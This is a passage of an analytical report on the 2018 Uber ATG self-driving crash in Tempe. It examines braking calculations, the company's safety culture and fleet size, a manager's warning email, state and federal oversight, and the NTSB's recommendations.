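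The NTSB published no similar calculation for Uber ATG's own brakes, but their effect can be roughly estimated. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43.2 mph) and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 22.3 metres from Herzberg. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², the square of its speed on reaching her would have been the square of its initial speed minus twice the deceleration times the distance: 19.3² − (2 × 7 × 22.3), or about 60. It would therefore have hit her at about 7.8 metres per second (17 mph) instead of 39 mph.

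The jerk limit would have removed most of that benefit. At 5 m/s³, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the car needed to reach Herzberg. Starting from no braking, the car would have slowed by only about 3.8 metres per second and hit her at about 35 mph. At 20 m/s³, the limit Uber ATG adopted after the crash, the same calculation gives about 23 mph. None of these estimates allows for the extra time Herzberg would have had to walk clear.

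Changing only one of the ADS's restrictions would have made little difference. Without the one-second delay, the ADS would have sounded the alert a second earlier but still wouldn't have braked hard, because it could no longer avoid the collision within its limits. If Uber ATG had kept the delay but allowed braking to soften the impact, the ADS would have had 0.2 seconds to brake and could have slowed the car by only about 3 mph, even if it had applied the full 7 m/s² at once.

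### The software after the crash

Uber ATG changed all of this before it resumed road tests. It shortened the delay in stages and then removed it, and the ADS could now brake hard even if that would only reduce the force of an impact. The software kept an object's tracking history when the classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Volvo's AEB stayed on while the ADS was driving. The company had planned some of its technical and operational changes before the crash.

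At the NTSB's request, Uber ATG ran the original sensor data through its September 2018 software to see how the changes would have affected the crash. It reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, at about 290 feet, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It also reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company ran the test itself and its engineers already knew the case. Tests on pedestrians they had never seen would be stronger evidence.

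Uber ATG also reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. But the company was then testing at much lower speeds than in Tempe, where its limit had been 45 mph, so it had not yet shown that the ADS could work without the delay at those higher speeds.

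## Safety culture, incident reports and the size of the fleet

Miller also complained that managers reviewed incidents too slowly and kept far more cars on the road than the engineers needed. The NTSB published a good deal about how Uber ATG organised safety, but very little about these two complaints.

### Two incidents

In November 2017 an Uber test car nearly caused a crash. Miller wrote a report and urged the company to investigate, but was told that "incidents like that happen all of the time", according to Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* (2018). This is probably the near miss described in MyJoyOnline's *Uber warned about self drive car crashes*, in which a driver in the next lane had to swerve to avoid the Uber car. A proper investigation took two weeks.

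The second incident happened in Pittsburgh, in daylight, in March 2018, according to a tweet by Efrati that Packt reproduced. A Volvo in the test fleet swerved off the road and drove along the sidewalk for several metres. Linder (2018), in *Self-driving Uber swerved onto Pittsburgh sidewalk just days before fatal crash*, reported Miller's complaint that the company "essentially ignored" this for days. Miller sent his email on 13 March, so it can't have been many days. If the software had steered the car onto the sidewalk, other cars running it might have done the same, which is the case for grounding a whole fleet at once.

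Miller's remark that Waymo might have done so is a former employee's guess, and he is not reported to have cited an example. He also described the safety procedures of Uber's truck project as relatively good and those of its car project as extremely inadequate, but he worked on the trucks himself, so he was not a neutral judge. He had worked for Anthony Levandowski at Waymo and at the truck company Otto, and was working for him again by December 2018. Meyhofer had replaced Levandowski as head of Uber's self-driving unit in 2017, so Miller may have been more inclined than most to find fault with Meyhofer's management.

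The answer Miller got in November may have been literally true. The Verge's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving program just days before fatal collision* (2018) put near misses at up to one every 100 miles, though it is unclear whether that figure was Miller's. At that rate, a fleet driving 280,000 miles every four weeks would have had up to 100 near misses a day. Managers could not have investigated each one thoroughly, and some were presumably trivial. But a company with that many near misses needs a reliable way to pick out the serious ones, and by Miller's account senior managers left logs unread for days or weeks.

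### What happened to the email

Uber told Linder that a manager had answered Miller by email, saying that the company would look into his claims and had a plan for doing so. If that manager was Miller's superior, this is compatible with Gizmodo's report that the executives never replied.

The executives' silence is weak evidence of a poor safety culture, because Miller wrote on a Tuesday, the crash happened the following Sunday, and he had left the company by then. Uber's treatment of him after the November near miss is better evidence, because the company had four months to act on the incident before Herzberg's death. A source who spoke to The Information supported Uber's statement that its internal review had covered Miller's points.

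### The missing safety structures

The NTSB found that, at the time of the crash, Uber ATG had no safety division and no manager responsible solely for assessing the risks of road tests. The head of operations was also the safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The unit had a technical team for system safety but no formal safety plan setting out who was responsible for what. According to the NTSB's operations report, it otherwise relied on Uber's eight corporate "norms". These include "We make bold bets" and "We value ideas over hierarchy", and none of them mentions safety.

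The investigators assessed the unit against the four parts of a safety management system (SMS), a formal scheme for managing risk across an organisation, and found weaknesses in all of them.

| Part of an SMS | Purpose | Weakness at Uber ATG |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | To set out methods, processes and responsibilities | No safety plan; sporadic drug testing |
| Safety risk management | To decide when new or different protections are necessary | Too few backup protections for the ADS |
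| Safety assurance | To check that protections work and to look for new risks | Poor oversight of operators, despite cameras in the cars |
| Safety promotion | To spread a safety culture through training and communication | No individual sign-off on policies; supervisors applied some only sporadically |

The board concluded that the unit's inadequate safety culture had contributed to the circumstances of the crash that killed Herzberg, including Vasquez's long distraction. The finding supports Miller's call, quoted by Corbett, for "a culture rooted in safety". But "safety culture" is a loose term, and investigators looking into a death will rarely conclude that the culture was good. The lack of a safety manager and a safety plan is firmer evidence, because anyone in the company could have noticed it before the crash.

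The NTSB did not examine Miller's complaint about incident reports. Incident reviews are part of safety assurance, but the NTSB based its criticism in that area on the operators' videos. Neither its analysis nor its 19 findings assess how managers handled incidents like the two Miller described. Its count of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes doesn't show this either, because it covered only cases involving contact or damage and would have excluded a near miss or a harmless trip along a sidewalk.

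Two reviews that Uber ATG commissioned after the crash give Miller some indirect support. The internal audit recommended building risk management into every phase of operations, setting guidelines on how, when and where to use public roads, and "consistently" requiring software to pass offline and track tests before using them. That wording suggests that some software had reached the road without passing those tests. The outside consultants recommended a safety management system (SMS), a senior manager for operational safety, and more ways for staff to communicate and give feedback. The last recommendation is closest to Miller's experience in November, but the NTSB's summary of the two reviews does not mention unread incident logs.

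### The size of the fleet

"I suspect an 85% reduction in fleet size wouldn't slow development," Miller wrote, as Packt quoted him. A cut of that size would have left the Tempe centre with 6 of its 40 cars. If the other figures are right, it would also have reduced the fleet's near misses from about 100 a day to 15, a much more realistic number to review.

The Tempe loop illustrates his point. Uber ATG's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. If these were full laps, they add up to 560,000 miles, almost a fifth of the roughly three million miles the whole fleet had covered. Yet the software still made no proper allowance for jaywalkers. The company needed to change the software, which more laps would not have done.

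A reasonable argument for a large fleet is that rare hazards only turn up over many miles, but the number of cars this justifies depends on how quickly engineers can use the data. The Verge thought that Uber's fleet was producing more data than the company could analyse, and reported The Information's speculation that Meyhofer put too much emphasis on miles driven. Miller was probably right to suggest a smaller fleet, but he wrote "I suspect", so his 85 percent cut was an estimate, and no published calculation supports 85 percent over, say, 50.

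The NTSB also did not consider whether the fleet was too large. It mentioned the fleet's size mainly as Uber ATG's reason for using one operator in each car.

Uber ATG later cut its fleet much more than Miller had proposed. Hawkins (2018) reported in *Uber’s self-driving cars return to public roads for the first time* that the company resumed road tests with two cars, and in November 2019 it was still testing only on the one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The cut was a precaution after a death, and it does not show whether a smaller fleet would have slowed development in 2018, because the company was changing its software, staff and test methods at the same time.

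### Pressure to show progress

Business Insider gave an explanation for the unit's priorities in November 2018, before Miller's email became public, after speaking to seven current and former employees and seeing internal documents. Its sources said the unit's leaders feared that Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's new chief executive, would cancel the project, and wanted to impress him with a smooth demonstration ride in about April 2018. A press report from March 2018, quoted by Mother Jones, had already described the planned ride and cited company documents that called Khosrowshahi's visit "Milestone 1: Confidence".

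It is less certain that preparing for the demonstration ride made the cars more dangerous. In November 2017 a member of the product team circulated a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a public demonstration at the end of the year. Two days later several engineers said they were turning off the ADS's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. The timing is suspicious, but the engineers' email gave safety as the reason, arguing that sudden manoeuvres could endanger other drivers. The NTSB likewise attributed the braking delay to false alarms and did not mention the demonstration. A smoother ride may have been a welcome side effect.

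Business Insider's sources also blamed bonuses paid for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received the bonuses and that it had ended them. But it conceded in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". If managers judge a car by how far it drives without help, operators may hesitate to take over when they should.

Other parts of the account closely match the later reviews. Employees said that nobody oversaw track testing as a whole and that teams did not know what other teams had switched off. They all called the unit's culture "toxic". They were anonymous and some may have had grudges, but the auditors recommended fixing similar problems with testing and communication.

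Business Insider also reported that a lead safety driver emailed Meyhofer a couple of days before the crash with a long list of grievances, chiefly about the loss of the second operator. This may be a garbled description of Miller's email, but Miller was a manager, and the coverage of his email does not mention long hours, one of the reported grievances. If there were two emails, Meyhofer received two warnings about the operators within a week.

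### Miller's proposals and Uber's changes

Miller wanted everyone on the project, from developers to operators, to have the authority to ground the fleet over a safety problem. After the crash, Uber ATG introduced "concern reporting", which lets any employee report an issue and request a halt to testing. This system is close to his proposal but weaker, because someone else still decides whether to stop testing.

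Miller also wanted Uber to stop testing after every accident, review even minor incidents immediately and give more staff access to the incident database. None of these three measures is among the changes the NTSB listed, though Uber did bring back the second operator. The closest change is the new camera system, which reports an inattentive operator to a supervisor, but it covers only one kind of incident.

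Uber ATG created a separate safety department under an experienced safety manager and moved operator training and operational safety into it, so these teams no longer answered to the people who developed and tested the cars. In this respect the company went further than Miller is reported to have asked. An employee with a complaint like his could then have taken it outside the operations department.

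The NTSB thought the organisational changes might bring the most long-term benefit, but concluded only that Uber ATG's plan for a safety management system (SMS) and closer oversight of operators began to address the deficiencies. In May 2019 the SMS was still "in its infancy", and the company expected completing it to take another four or five years.

### Arizona and the federal regulator

Miller's email, as reported, was about Uber. The NTSB also criticised the governments that let the company test as it did.

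When Uber ATG began testing in Arizona, the state's only requirement specific to automated driving was that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, should direct it if necessary. On 1 March 2018 the governor issued a new order requiring companies that tested cars with nobody inside to declare that the cars met certain basic conditions, but the state's transport department had no process for checking the declarations. Cars with an operator were exempt, so Uber ATG never had to submit anything. The governor suspended its testing eight days after the crash. As of November 2019, the state had not changed its requirements, and other developers could still test as Uber ATG had.

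Pennsylvania had no testing guidance when the Uber car drove along the Pittsburgh sidewalk. The state introduced a voluntary permit after the Tempe crash, when California already required one. All six companies that applied in Pennsylvania had to supply more information before the state approved them.

A permit process might have led someone to ask how Uber ATG kept a lone operator attentive, and its infrequent video checks were an inadequate safeguard. It is uncertain whether that question would have prevented the crash. The NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured how well state rules work. It also cited criticism that California's requirement to report ADS disengagements could let a company improve its figures by leaving the system in control in riskier situations.

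The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked developers to assess their own safety in 12 areas. Submitting the assessment was voluntary, and the agency did not evaluate the ones it received. Only 16 companies had submitted one by the time of the NTSB's report, while 62 had permits to test in California. Uber ATG submitted its assessment in November 2018, almost eight months after Herzberg's death. In his concurring statement, Landsberg urged NHTSA to "put safety first and technology advancement second". The board listed Arizona's transport department among the contributing factors, but not NHTSA.

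The day after the board adopted its report, its chairman told a Senate committee that he remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other companies doing similar tests (Sumwalt 2019, in *Highly Automated Vehicles*).

### The recommendations

The NTSB (2019) sent out six recommendations on 11 December and asked for replies within 90 days.

| Number | Recipient | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
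| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Make safety self-assessments mandatory for companies testing on public roads |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate the assessments, including how companies monitor operators |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risks and inattentive operators |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have experts evaluate each application before granting a permit |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state officials | Inform the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt both Arizona measures |
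| H-19-52 | Uber ATG | Complete the SMS |

NHTSA (2020) replied on 6 March, declining to make the assessments mandatory "at this time". It argued that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such information and that the voluntary approach was the quickest way to achieve transparency and safety. The lack of agreement is a reasonable objection to H-19-48 but a weak one to H-19-47, because a regulator can require companies to disclose their safety plans before deciding how to grade them. NHTSA nevertheless asked the board to classify its response to both recommendations as "Open-Acceptable". Sumwalt told the senators that the board had classified an earlier NHTSA response as unacceptable, after the agency declined to check whether carmakers restricted partly automated systems to suitable roads.

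The letter to Uber ATG was addressed to Eric Meyhofer, who was by then the unit's chief executive and had been one of the seven recipients of Miller's email. The company had told investigators that it expected to finish the SMS by 2024. Uber gave up the unit well before then, after spending five years and $2.5 billion on it, according to Peers in *Uber's Costly Exit From Self-Driving Car Business*.
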